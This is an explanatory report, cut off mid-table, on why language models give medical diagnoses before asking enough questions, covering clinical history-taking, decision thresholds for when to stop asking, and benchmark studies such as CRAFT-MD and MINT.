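# Why language models diagnose too early and ask too few questions

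## The diagnostic interview and the habit of answering too soon

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Many people now ask chatbots about their symptoms. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which one in six American adults consults a chatbot about health at least once a month. The models do well on medical licensing questions, where an examiner has already written down the relevant facts. A patient's message seldom contains all of those facts, so someone has to ask for the rest. Models often name a diagnosis or give specific advice before the available facts justify it, a habit called premature commitment.

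In an invented exchange, a woman of 38 types that she has had a pressing headache on both sides of her head since yesterday afternoon, and that work has been bad this week. She asks what it could be. The chatbot replies, without asking how the headache began, that this sounds like a tension-type headache. It explains that stress and long hours at a screen often bring these on, suggests paracetamol, water and an early night, and adds that she should see a doctor if the pain persists.

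The reply is plausible. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, describes tension-type headache as a pressing or tightening pain on both sides of the head, mild or moderate, which routine activity does not make worse. The woman's message fits on the two features she happened to mention. But NICE also tells clinicians to consider further investigation or referral for any headache that comes on suddenly and reaches its maximum within five minutes, because such an onset can mean bleeding around the brain (a subarachnoid haemorrhage). Nothing she wrote settles whether hers began that way. A clinician with the guideline in mind would have asked something like this:

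- How did it start, and how long did the pain take to reach its worst?
- How bad is it now, and does moving about make it worse?
- Have you had headaches before, and is this one different?
- Any fever, vomiting, weakness, confusion or drowsiness?
- Have you hit your head in the past three months?
- Does coughing, exercise, standing up or lying down bring it on?
- Have you ever had cancer, or anything that weakens your immune system?
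- What do you take for headaches, and how often?

In *Secondary headache in emergency*, Carolei and Ripa (2015) also list onset first among the things a thorough headache history should cover.

The chatbot would most likely have been right anyway. According to *Emergency MRI in acute dizziness and headache*, a review from August 2026, most headaches are benign, and there are no good figures for how reliably the warning signs identify the dangerous ones. Doctors' notes also have gaps. *Headache in the Neurological Emergency Department* covers 1,020 patients who came to a hospital in Rostock with headache as their main symptom between 2013 and 2016. None of the doctors' notes included all nine warning signs that the researchers looked for, and none recorded whether the pain had started suddenly, though a doctor may have asked, heard "no" and written nothing down. It would therefore be wrong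 to compare the chatbot with a flawless clinician. The problem with the invented reply is that the chatbot could have sent the same words to a woman whose headache came on within seconds, if she hadn't mentioned that.

Something similar happened in a trial by Bean and colleagues, in which members of the public acted out written scenarios with chatbots that are now old. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

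### The parts of an interview

Doctors rely heavily on the interview. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) cites a belief that in some settings 60–80% of diagnoses come from the patient's history, before any examination or test. Medical students learn early to take the history in a conventional order.

The interview begins with the chief complaint, the reason the patient came, in her own words: a headache since yesterday. The history of the present illness then fills in the details. *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking*, an August 2026 study, includes a checklist of what this history covers: onset, location, duration, character, severity, progression, what makes the symptom better or worse, which treatments the patient has tried and whether they worked, and any injury. The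 woman in the example volunteered the location, the character and a rough duration, and the chatbot answered before learning anything else on the list.

Past history covers earlier and continuing illnesses and operations, which can change what a symptom means. NICE asks clinicians to consider investigating a new headache in someone who has had a cancer known to spread to the brain, though the same headache in another patient might not need investigating. The clinician also asks about medicines, and *The History and Physical in Cancer Care* includes nutritional supplements and complementary therapies among them. This question is especially relevant to headache because painkillers taken regularly for three months or more can themselves cause headaches. Family history helps identify inherited risk. Social history covers smoking, alcohol, work and how the patient lives.

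In the review of systems, the clinician goes through the body's organ systems and asks about symptoms the patient has not mentioned. The earlier parts of the interview mostly follow up what the patient has said, so they can miss symptoms she did not think worth mentioning. A patient with a headache and a red, painful eye may not connect the two, and may not mention seeing haloes around lights. Together, these symptoms suggest acute glaucoma, which NICE includes among its reasons to look further.

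Throughout, the clinician listens for red flags, which are symptoms or facts, such as the sudden onset, that point to a dangerous condition and call for urgent action. The interview produces a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the findings so far, ordered by likelihood or danger. The two orderings can differ sharply. After the woman's first message, tension-type headache ranks first by likelihood, while a haemorrhage ranks near the top by danger. Her answer about onset would move the haemorrhage up or down more than almost any other finding.

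Clinicians' reasoning does not quite follow the order on paper. *Perception of the usability and implementation of a metacognitive mnemonic* sets out the usual account, in which a doctor quickly generates hypotheses by recognising a pattern, then evaluates them more slowly against one another, going back and forth between the two steps. An early guess is therefore normal, and it helps the doctor decide what to ask next. The error is to treat the guess as final while a missing answer could still change the decision.

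### Premature closure

Clinicians call the human form of this error premature closure. Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, reproduces a definition in which the doctor ends the decision process too soon and accepts a diagnosis before fully verifying it, along with the motto "When the diagnosis is made, the thinking stops." He distinguishes this from anchoring, which is locking on to an early impression and failing to adjust it when later information disagrees. His example involves both errors. A 44-year-old man came to hospital with two days of headache and difficulty finding words. A biopsy suggested vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, and his doctors started steroids on a provisional diagnosis. He felt better, but this was weak evidence for vasculitis because steroids also relieve the swelling around a tumour. Over the following weeks, his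 doctors stopped describing the diagnosis as provisional in their notes and stopped thinking of it that way, although repeated scans showed the lesions growing. Four months after he first came in, a second biopsy found an aggressive brain tumour.

Researchers disagree about whether premature closure is itself a bias. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, argue that it results from a doctor's confidence in an early hypothesis. They gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some with a striking but misleading detail at the beginning or the end. A misleading detail at the beginning cut mean diagnostic accuracy from 0.27 to 0.11, and the students also read faster, taking 0.44 seconds per word instead of 0.49. When the detail came at the end, accuracy fell less and reading time did not change significantly. This pattern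 is consistent with students settling on a diagnosis early and skimming the rest. Al Essa and colleagues concede that it is not conclusive, because students who read on only to confirm a first idea might also read faster, and because the instructions had told everyone to hurry and that first impressions are often correct.

Premature commitment, the term used for models, has a narrower meaning. It describes only how an answer compares with the facts available when the model gave it, so we can apply it without assuming that the model reasons like a hurried doctor.

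### How a chat model takes part

A chat model takes part in an interview one reply at a time, basing each reply on the conversation so far and any standing instructions from the company that runs the service. The reply may be a question, an answer, or both, as when a chatbot names tension headache and then asks whether the pain came on suddenly. The patient may well stop reading at the diagnosis. In an ordinary chat, nothing outside the model determines when it stops asking questions. It has no form to complete, and the software does not hold back an answer until the model has asked about the patient's medicines.

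*Use of Self-Reported Computerized Medical History Taking for Acute Chest Pain* describes CLEOS, an older kind of history-taking program that patients use on a tablet in the emergency department. A set of rules interprets each answer and selects the next question, and the program works through the organ systems as well as the complaint. Its designers decided in advance what a complete history is, whereas a chat model has to decide this again at every turn.

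### The same cases as text and as conversation

*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, January 2025) presented CRAFT-MD, an early large test of the harm done by answering too soon. It tested the November 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, so its results do not show how often current models answer too early.

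Johri and colleagues tested language models on 2,000 vignettes, short written patient cases drawn mostly from a bank of US licensing questions. Each model diagnosed every case under two conditions. In one, it read the whole vignette. In the other, it interviewed a simulated patient, a second language model that had the vignette and was told to reveal only what it was asked for. The researchers told the tested model to ask one question at a time, continue until "100% confident", and then give exactly one diagnosis. The conversation ended when the model announced a final diagnosis or sent a reply without a question mark. The researchers ran every conversation five times and scored the models both with and without four answer choices.

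| Share of diagnoses correct | Vignette, four choices | Conversation, four choices | Vignette, no choices | Conversation, no choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 62.7% | 48.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7% | 46.7% | 37.5% | 16.9% |
| Mistral-7B (v2) | 63.7% | 42.6% | 22.2% | 6.6% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 39.5% | 31.9% | 16.9% | 6.6% |

Every model did worse in conversation. Several things changed at once between the two conditions, so stopping questions too soon may not explain the whole drop.

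In conversation, the facts arrived scattered over many turns. To test how much that mattered, Johri and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the simulated patient's answers as a single paragraph and gave that to the models. With answer choices, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 62.7% to 66.9%, recovering about a fifth of the accuracy it had lost in conversation. Without choices, the gain was negligible. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from facts that never came up in the conversation, although the rewriting may also have lost a few.

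Facts can fail to come up in an interview for reasons other than the model stopping early. Some vignettes included examination findings and laboratory results, which a patient might not be able to report and which the instructions did not tell the model to ask about. The simulated patient gave relevant and complete answers 94.25% of the time, but was sometimes unreliable when asked about things outside its case file.

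A smaller set of conversations also provides direct evidence of early stopping. Dermatologists read 180 of the conversations about skin disease, 45 for each model, and judged whether a single most likely diagnosis was possible when the model stopped asking questions. It was possible in 53% of GPT-4's conversations and 31% of GPT-3.5's. They also judged that GPT-4 had gathered the complete relevant history in 71% of its conversations. The difference between 53% and 71% suggests that some cases contained too little information for a single most likely diagnosis, however well the model asked, and the dermatologists felt that many of the publicly available cases needed a photograph. Even so, GPT-4 stopped with relevant history missing in more than a quarter of its conversations, despite instructions to continue until it was certain. From here on, this report focuses on that one cause of the fall,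 in which the model stops asking while facts it could have obtained are still missing.

Answering too soon does not seem to be unavoidable for language models. Tu and colleagues at Google trained a system called AMIE specifically for diagnostic dialogue, using simulated consultations with automated feedback. They compared it with 20 primary care physicians in text-chat consultations with actors playing patients. AMIE's diagnoses were about as accurate when it worked from the physicians' conversations as when it worked from its own, so it had apparently gathered information about as well as they had. However, the developers evaluated their own system, the physicians were not used to consulting by text chat, and the comparison does not show what the special training changed.

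Researchers can look for three possible causes of the habit. The first is training. Developers reward models for single replies that raters like, so if raters prefer a complete answer to a question back, the model learns to answer. The second is overconfidence, in which the model gives its first diagnosis a higher probability than the facts support and so answers too early. The third is a failure to represent what is not yet known. If the model hasn't been told when the headache began, and nothing in its computation represents that gap, then nothing prompts it to ask.

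These explanations can all be true, but they predict different things about the chatbot in the headache example. If training is the only cause, the chatbot should be able to name the speed of onset when asked what information is missing. If it is overconfident, the probability it states for tension headache should be too high. If it has no representation of the missing information, asking what is missing should not help much.

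## When enough is known to name a diagnosis

The woman with the headache did not say how it began. She also did not say whether she smokes, whether her parents had strokes or whether her ankles swell. Patients always leave something out, so an answer is not premature merely because the chatbot gave it before hearing everything. To call an answer premature, a researcher needs a standard for which missing facts matter.

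At least three standards could determine when enough is known. Under determinacy, a decision is ready once no missing fact could change it. Under value of information, a question is worth asking if the expected improvement in decisions outweighs the trouble of asking it. Under clinical convention, a history is complete once it covers the expected domains, from the chief complaint to the review of systems. By all three standards, the chatbot should have asked how the headache began, but they differ on when it may stop asking questions after that.

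### Facts that cannot change the decision

Determinacy is easiest to see in a clinical score with fixed cut-offs. Emergency doctors use the HEART score to judge how likely a patient with chest pain is to have a heart attack or another serious cardiac event in the following weeks. *Chest pain in the emergency room* (Pommier, Portella and colleagues, 2026) lists the score's five components. The last is troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood.

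| Component | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Slightly suspicious | Moderately suspicious | Highly suspicious |
| ECG (heart tracing) | Normal | Nonspecific changes | Significant ST depression |
| Age | Under 45 | 45 to 64 | 65 or over |
| Risk factors | None known | 1 or 2 | 3 or more, or known arterial disease |
| Troponin | Within the normal limit | 1 to 2 times the limit | More than twice the limit |

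A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate and 7 or more high. A 50-year-old smoker with a slightly suspicious story and a normal ECG has 2 points before his troponin result comes back. The result could make his total 2, 3 or 4, and 4 would move him to moderate risk, so the doctor needs it. A 30-year-old with the same story, a normal ECG and no risk factors has 0 points. Troponin can raise her total to 2 at most, which is still low risk.

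This arithmetic comes from *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026), which calls a category determined when it is the only one still possible. A missing fact is relevant to the decision if its value could change the category for at least one combination of the other missing facts. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to any score with a cut-off by working out the lowest and highest totals still possible. If the lowest reaches the cut-off, or the highest falls short of it, the decision is determined even though facts are missing.

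One of their examples is CHADS2, a score for stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. An earlier stroke gives 2 points, and 2 points mean high risk. A doctor who knows about the stroke can therefore classify the patient as high risk without asking about diabetes or blood pressure.

The range has to include unlikely values. Only 3% of the chest-pain patients whom Pommier and colleagues studied had a troponin above twice the limit, so the smoker's result will probably be normal, but his risk category is undetermined until the doctor sees that result. Treating an unrecorded finding as normal hides this uncertainty. Vera Zúñiga tested that approach on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases covering six clinical scores, half of them built so that the notes didn't settle the risk category. It put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category, although its overall accuracy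 was 91.2%.

Often more than one fact is missing, and the doctor needs to know which of them would together be enough to name a diagnosis. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. The player knows that an animal can swim, which leaves a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. The player may ask whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers.

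A set of facts is sufficient if learning them would identify the animal whatever the answers are. It is a minimal sufficient set if no smaller set is sufficient. In this game, the minimal sufficient set contains all three facts. The player needs to know about feathers to tell the penguin from the turtle, about eggs to tell the dolphin from the turtle, and about gills to tell the turtle from an egg-laying shark.

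The player needs three questions in the worst case. If the animal has gills, it is the shark, and the player can stop after one question. The turtle is the animal that takes all three. Huang and colleagues give the penguin as an example instead, but this seems to be a slip, because the penguin is the only candidate with feathers.

Suppose a man has 2 HEART points from his age and his story, his ECG is normal, and the doctor knows neither his risk factors nor his troponin. His total could be anything from 2 to 6, and the minimal set of facts sufficient to settle his risk category includes both missing ones. If his troponin is above twice the limit, his total is 4 to 6, which is moderate risk whatever his risk factors are. If it is normal, his total is 2 to 4, which could be low or moderate risk, so the doctor still has to ask about his risk factors. A good interviewer therefore has to reconsider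 after every answer whether to stop.

Determinacy has the advantage of excluding lucky guesses. Huang and colleagues report that a 30-billion-parameter model gets roughly 60–70% of cases right from the opening facts alone on MediQ, a test of interactive medical reasoning. Some of those correct answers may still have been premature by this standard, because a different answer could have fitted the same facts.

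But the known facts settle a decision only under a particular rule, and that rule may be poor. The 30-year-old would stay in the low-risk category even with a badly raised troponin, a strong sign of heart damage. Ashburn, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk*, write that sending such a patient home "seems untenable". *The Fast and the Furious*, a review of chest-pain protocols, cites a study of 1,070 patients in which five people with heart attacks had low-risk HEART scores, though all five had raised troponin on repeated tests. A later version of the score, the HEART Pathway, classes a patient as low risk only if two troponin tests, three hours apart, are both normal, so the 30-year-old's missing result would matter.

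Pommier and colleagues have data on how much this matters in practice. If the other four components of the score add up to 0 or 1, troponin cannot move a patient out of the low-risk category. This was true of 653 of the 1,807 people who came to a hospital in Dijon with chest pain in 2019. Two of the 653 had slightly raised troponin, and the researchers found no deaths, heart attacks or urgent procedures to reopen an artery in the group within 45 days. They searched hospital and regional emergency records without contacting patients, so they could have missed events elsewhere. Even if they missed none, finding no events in a group this size is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.46%. They recommend using the shortened score alongside troponin testing, not in place of it. A doctor still has to judge whether a risk of that size justifies another test, even when the result cannot change the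 risk category.

### What a question is worth

To compare risks with costs, doctors can use a method that Pauker and Kassirer introduced in 1975 and extended to testing in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). It starts with a treatment that helps people who have a disease and harms people who don't. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, define the benefit B as the difference treatment makes to a patient with the disease, and the harm H as what it costs a patient without it. If the chance of disease is p, treating gains p × B on average and loses (1 − p) × H. The two are equal at the treatment threshold:

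treatment threshold = H / (H + B)

A doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above a threshold, which depends on how much the treatment helps the sick and harms the healthy. If the benefit is 99 times the harm, the threshold is 1%.

Now add a test that is sometimes wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, derive two more thresholds from these figures:

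testing threshold = (1 − specificity) × H / [(1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B]

test-treatment threshold = specificity × H / [specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

A test is useful only when the probability of disease is between the testing threshold and the test-treatment threshold, where the result decides what the doctor does. Below that range, the disease would be too unlikely to treat even after a positive result, and above it, the disease would be too likely to leave untreated even after a negative one. De Rooij and colleagues add that a costly or harmful test may not be worth doing even within the range, especially just above the lower threshold.

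A question to a patient works like a test. Its value is the difference between two averages:

value of asking = expected benefit of the best decision after hearing the answer − expected benefit of the best decision now

The interviewer should ask a question if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of asking. An answer can change the probabilities a lot and still be useless if the doctor would do the same thing either way.

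Pauker and Kassirer considered a single test, often a risky one, that a doctor might order after taking the history. Other researchers have widened the method. *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* covers the whole diagnostic process, starting with the history. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* includes referring patients and telling them a diagnosis among the actions that need a threshold, so the method is relevant to a chatbot that cannot prescribe.

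The headache case shows how this works, with invented numbers. Suppose that the chance of a brain haemorrhage, given only the woman's first message, is 0.5%, and that a doctor would order a scan if the chance were above 1%. Suppose also that 90% of haemorrhages begin suddenly, and so do 10% of benign headaches. Out of 10,000 women who send the same message:

| | Sudden onset | Gradual onset | All |
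|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Benign headache | 995 | 8,955 | 9,950 |
| Chance of haemorrhage | 4.3% | 0.06% | 0.5% |

Without the question, no one gets a scan, because the 0.5% risk is below the 1% threshold. Asking it leads to scans for the 1,040 women with a sudden onset, which find 45 of the 50 haemorrhages. A 1% threshold implies that scanning a woman with a haemorrhage does 99 times as much good as an unnecessary scan does harm. The good done by the 45 useful scans therefore equals the harm of 4,455 unnecessary ones, but only 995 of the scans are unnecessary. Averaged over all 10,000 women, the net benefit of asking is about a third of the harm of one unnecessary scan, which surely outweighs the effort of typing a reply about how the pain began.

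A model that is 99.5% sure of a benign cause should therefore still ask. If the question has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, its testing threshold is 0.11%, so the answer could change the decision until the model is about 99.9% sure the cause is benign.

*Subarachnoid Hemorrhage Causing a Seizure* (Rainer, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which only half of patients with a haemorrhage from a burst aneurysm had a thunderclap headache, the kind that peaks almost at once. Replacing the example's 90% with 50% lowers the chance of a haemorrhage after a yes to 2.5%, which is still enough for a scan. The scan threshold affects the conclusion more. If the doctor would scan only above 5%, a yes would no longer change the decision, and by this calculation the question would be worthless.

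People disagree widely about such thresholds. For tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues calculated treatment thresholds of around 2–3%, while most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. Doctors may set higher thresholds because they mind harming a patient with an unnecessary drug more than failing to treat. Djulbegovic and colleagues say few clinicians use the method because calculated thresholds differ from actual practice.

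The value of a question also depends on what the patient has already said. Carpenter, Hussain and colleagues (2016), in *Spontaneous Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, pooled studies of emergency patients with headache and found that neck pain multiplies the odds of a haemorrhage by 4.1. If the first question were about neck pain, a yes could raise the invented 0.5% chance to about 2%, enough to justify a scan. Once the woman has said that her headache came on gradually, a yes would raise the chance only from 0.06% to 0.23%, if the two symptoms are independent. That rise is too small to change what should be done about a possible haemorrhage.

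### Why a likely diagnosis is not enough

The decision to stop asking questions should take account of what happens if the diagnosis is wrong. Stopping as soon as one diagnosis is, for example, 95% likely would be simpler, but it leaves this out. According to Ashburn and colleagues, fewer than 10% of people who come to American emergency departments with chest pain have an acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. A program that told all of them they didn't have one would be right more than 90% of the time without asking anything, but it would miss every case. Most emergency doctors want to miss fewer than 1% of cases.

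The probability that justifies acting varies with the illness and the treatment. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. The threshold for a single disease can also vary with the patient's condition. De Rooij and colleagues describe an experiment in which doctors chose what to do for hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. The estimated probability of tuberculosis at which doctors would treat was 79.6% for a stable patient in hospital and 3.4% for an unstable one.

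A probability also doesn't show whether any useful questions remain. Imagine two women who each have a 0.5% chance of haemorrhage. The first has answered every question her doctor could think of, and the second hasn't said how her headache began. The doctor can stop questioning the first but should ask the second more, even though the most likely diagnosis is equally likely in both. All of this assumes that the stated probability is right, and a model's 99.5% is reliable only if the model is well calibrated.

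Sometimes the advice is clear long before the diagnosis. If the woman had written that the pain reached its worst within seconds, she would need urgent assessment, though the cause would still be uncertain. *Other primary headaches* cites a yearly rate of 43 sudden-onset headaches per 100,000 adults, of which 38 had no dangerous cause. A chatbot could reasonably tell her to go to hospital at once, but it would not have enough information to diagnose a haemorrhage.

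### The conventional history and the cost of asking everything

Clinical convention doesn't require probabilities. A reader can compare a transcript with a list of domains and see what the interviewer left out. Covering the listed domains can also reveal diseases that nobody had considered. The calculation above compares haemorrhage with benign headache, so it wouldn't prompt a question about the patient's eyes. A review of systems might prompt that question and could therefore catch acute glaucoma.

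But the lists differ. *Dyskinesia as a unique presentation of subarachnoid hemorrhage*, a case report, recommends asking about a family history of brain haemorrhage, high blood pressure, tobacco, and drugs such as cocaine and methamphetamine. NICE's headache guidance suggested none of these questions for the woman in the example. The dermatologists who read GPT-4's interviews also found that a complete history does not always settle the diagnosis.

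The standards lead to different advice once the interview gets beyond the first obvious question.

| What the interviewer knows | Determinacy | Value of information | Clinical convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache, onset unknown | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Headache, gradual onset, neck pain unknown | Ask | Stop, if haemorrhage is the only worry | Ask |
| Chest pain, 0 HEART points, troponin unknown | Stop | Depends on how often troponin is raised and what the doctor would do about it | Test |
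| Atrial fibrillation and an earlier stroke, rest of CHADS2 unknown | Stop | Stop | Ask |

Determinacy is a stricter standard than value of information in the second headache case because some unlikely combination of neck pain, collapse and other symptoms could still justify a scan. Outside a scoring system, such a combination almost always exists, so an interviewer who insisted on determinacy might never finish. Even within a scoring system, the documented facts are often insufficient. Vera Zúñiga had a language model read 584 published case reports, and the documented facts determined the patient's category in only 52% of them; for the HEART score, the figure was 13%.

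Asking for every missing item is cautious, but many of the questions may be unnecessary. Vera Zúñiga compared a program that did this on the synthetic cases with one that asked only for items that could change the category. Both were 99.4% accurate, but the first asked 1.78 questions per case and the second asked 0.92, and 48% of the first program's questions could not have affected the result. The comparison probably understates the value of thoroughness, because a missing item in these cases could matter only through its effect on the score.

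The larger burden comes from the investigations that follow false alarms. Suppose a doctor asks eight questions about warning signs, 10% of people with benign headaches say yes to each, and any yes leads to a scan. If the answers are independent, 57% of people with benign headaches will get a scan. That example is invented too, but the Ottawa rule, a checklist for deciding who needs investigation for a haemorrhage, has a similar problem. According to *Management of patients presenting to the emergency department*, a systematic review, strict use of the rule would send 76% of patients without a haemorrhage for further investigation.

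Even a simple blood test can do more harm than good. *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* cites a calculation by Pauker and Kassirer's method for D-dimer, a blood test for possible clots in the lungs. It found that doctors should not order the test if the chance of a clot is below 1.8%, because a positive result would oblige them to do a CT scan whose risks outweigh its benefits. *Application of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria (PERC rule) and age-adjusted D-Dimer* gives a figure of 24% for incidental findings on scans, such as nodules, which cause anxiety and further expense. For suspected brain haemorrhage, Carpenter and colleagues say some of the excess testing happens because few people have proposed a sensible probability below which doctors need not test.

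In a chat, each question also makes the patient more likely to lose patience and leave before answering. A chatbot can reduce that risk by making its advice conditional. It could tell the woman to seek emergency care if the pain reached its worst within minutes, and explain what else might be causing it if it didn't. She would then have advice for either case without first being asked how quickly the pain came on, provided she reads all of it and correctly judges which part applies to her.

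## How early models answer when a case is revealed in stages

In an open conversation, the facts a model learns depend on the questions it asks. If its diagnosis is wrong, it may have stopped too soon or asked about the wrong things, and the transcript doesn't always show which. Researchers can avoid this problem by removing the questions and showing the model a vignette one piece at a time. After each piece, the model chooses whether to answer or wait. In a staged case, every model gets the same facts in the same order and controls only when it answers.

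In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built MINT, a set of 1,035 staged cases, and tested 11 models on it. Most of the cases (799) come from the vignettes that Johri and colleagues used for CRAFT-MD, and the rest come from other medical exam questions. A separate language model split the cases into pieces that each held one kind of information, such as the patient's age and sex, the vital signs or a laboratory result. Cases averaged about nine turns. To check whether the splitting had lost facts, Fang and colleagues also rejoined the pieces and gave them to each model in a single message. Accuracy was on average only 0.76 percentage points lower than with the original text.

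### The same facts with the question first or last

In the question-first condition, a case runs like this:

1. The model receives the diagnostic question and the answer options, but no facts about the patient. Its instructions tell it to wait if the information is insufficient.
2. It receives the pieces of the case one at a time. After each one it replies "wait", "answer" or "change", and states how confident it is.
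3. After the last piece, the researchers compare its first answer with its final one.

In the question-last condition, the model receives the same pieces in the same order but doesn't see the question or the options until the final turn, when it answers once. This condition measures how well a model diagnoses from scattered facts when it can't commit early. It doesn't test whether the model waits to answer, because there is nothing to answer until the end. Fang and colleagues describe it as an analytic control and not a realistic way to run a consultation, where the patient usually opens with the question.

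The models differed widely in how long they waited to answer. Med42-70B, an open medical model from 2024, answered 99.9% of the cases as soon as it saw the question and options, before it had any facts about the patient. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, did this in 5.9% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2026, in 3.7%. In cases with nine turns, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer at turn 3.7 on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at turn 6.5.

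The paper's abstract reports that over 55% of answers came within the first two turns. This figure seems to describe only GPT-5-mini, in conversations of 4, 8, 12 and 16 turns, rather than all 11 models, and it is not a general rate for language models. It is also hard to reconcile with the nine-turn cases, where the first answer came at turn 3.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4. With that average and spread, fewer than half of the answers can have come by turn 2. The shorter conversations may have raised the figure, or the researchers may have counted turns differently.

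The table gives results for four of the models on the 600 cases from MedQA, a bank of US licensing questions. The percentages for first and final answers exclude cases a model never answered.

| MedQA cases | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Correct with question last | Correct with all facts in one message | Never answered (question first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med42-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% | 0.0% |
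| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 95.5% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% | 94.1% | 21.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 73.1% | 76.4% | 75.6% | 78.3% | 50.3% |

Almost all of Med42-70B's first answers were blind guesses, but they were correct more often than the 25% expected from picking randomly among four options. The options may contain hints, or some of these public questions may have been in the model's training data.

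### What happens after an early answer

GPT-5-mini's first answers were 19 points less accurate than its answers when it received all the facts in one message. By the end of the case, it had recovered nearly all of that loss. For this model, an early answer does harm mainly if someone acts on it. The woman with the headache, for example, might read "tension-type headache" and close the chat before she mentions how the pain began.

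Weaker models recovered less. Med42-70B finished with 68.3% of its answers correct, against 79.0% when the question came last. It had the same facts in the same order both times, so the early guess seems to have made its later answers worse. MedGemma-1.5-4B, a small medical model, hardly recovered, going from 31.8% correct in its first answers to 32.4% in its final ones. It reached 57.0% when the question came last. Part of the shortfall arises because models generally do worse when information arrives over many turns. Even with the question last, Med42-70B scored 7 points lower than it did with a single message.

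According to the paper, deferring the question improves the accuracy of first answers by up to 62.6%. That maximum is Med42-70B's rise from 29.3% to 91.9% on one set of skin cases, and it compares the model's answer before it had seen any facts with its answer after it had seen all of them. GPT-5-mini's rise on MedQA, from 76.5% to 95.0%, is a better guide to how much accuracy a more capable model loses by answering early.

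Fang and colleagues also counted how often models changed their answers. On MedQA, GPT-5-mini went from wrong to right in 20.0% of cases and from right to wrong in 1.7%, which raised its accuracy from 76.5% to 94.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from wrong to right in 6.2% of the cases it answered (roughly 29) and from right to wrong in 0.6% (roughly 3). The abstract gives a ratio of up to 10.6 to 1 between the two kinds of change, but so few answers went from right to wrong that a handful of cases could change the ratio a lot.

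Frequent revision doesn't necessarily improve a model's answers. OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, changed its answer in 93.0% of MedQA cases, but it changed a right answer to a wrong one slightly more often (19.2% of cases) than it corrected a wrong one (17.6%).

The test probably makes correction easier than it would be in practice. An exam vignette has one right answer, and its later findings mostly support that answer, whereas a real patient may later mention something irrelevant or misleading. The instructions also offered the model the reply "change" at every turn. Even on exam cases, a strong model may not recover. When Fang and colleagues rearranged 249 MedQA cases for the laboratory experiment described below, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only 71–81% right in the end, compared with 90–94% when the question came last.

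### Waiting too long

MedGemma-27B, a larger medical model from Google, had the opposite problem. It gave no answer in 50.3% of MedQA cases, though its first answers were nearly as accurate as its answers with all the facts. If we count the unanswered cases as failures, it diagnosed about 38% of the 600 patients correctly. When the question came last, it answered almost every case and got about 75% right, so it could use the facts when it did answer.

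Counting correct diagnoses across all patients also changes how the other models compare. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks better than GPT-5-mini on first answers, but it left more than a fifth of the cases unanswered, so it correctly diagnosed only about 73% of all patients. GPT-5-mini answered much earlier and correctly diagnosed about 94%. A test has to count unanswered cases as well as premature answers, because a model that always waited would never be premature.

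The set-up may have caused some of the excessive waiting. The instructions for the question-first condition didn't specify how many pieces the case would come in, so a model could have replied "wait" to the last one as if more were coming.

The models in MINT could wait for more facts but couldn't ask for them, though they could in a real conversation. The results therefore show when the models chose to answer, but not whether they would have asked useful questions. Picking the best of four diagnoses may also take far fewer facts than excluding everything a doctor would worry about. If the headache case offered tension-type headache alongside three plainly wrong options, a model could answer correctly without knowing how the pain began.

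### What a laboratory result does to the timing

Some facts seem to prompt models to answer more than others do. Fang and colleagues took the 249 MedQA cases with laboratory findings and moved those findings to an early, middle or late turn without changing the facts. They give detailed timings for GPT-5-mini in cases with ten turns. They separate diseases that doctors diagnose largely from laboratory results, such as infections and blood disorders, from those where these results matter less, such as skin and neurological diseases.

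| First answer given at the turn with the laboratory result | Result at turn 2 | Result at turn 5 | Result at turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab-dependent diseases | 88.0% | 16.0% | 8.0% |
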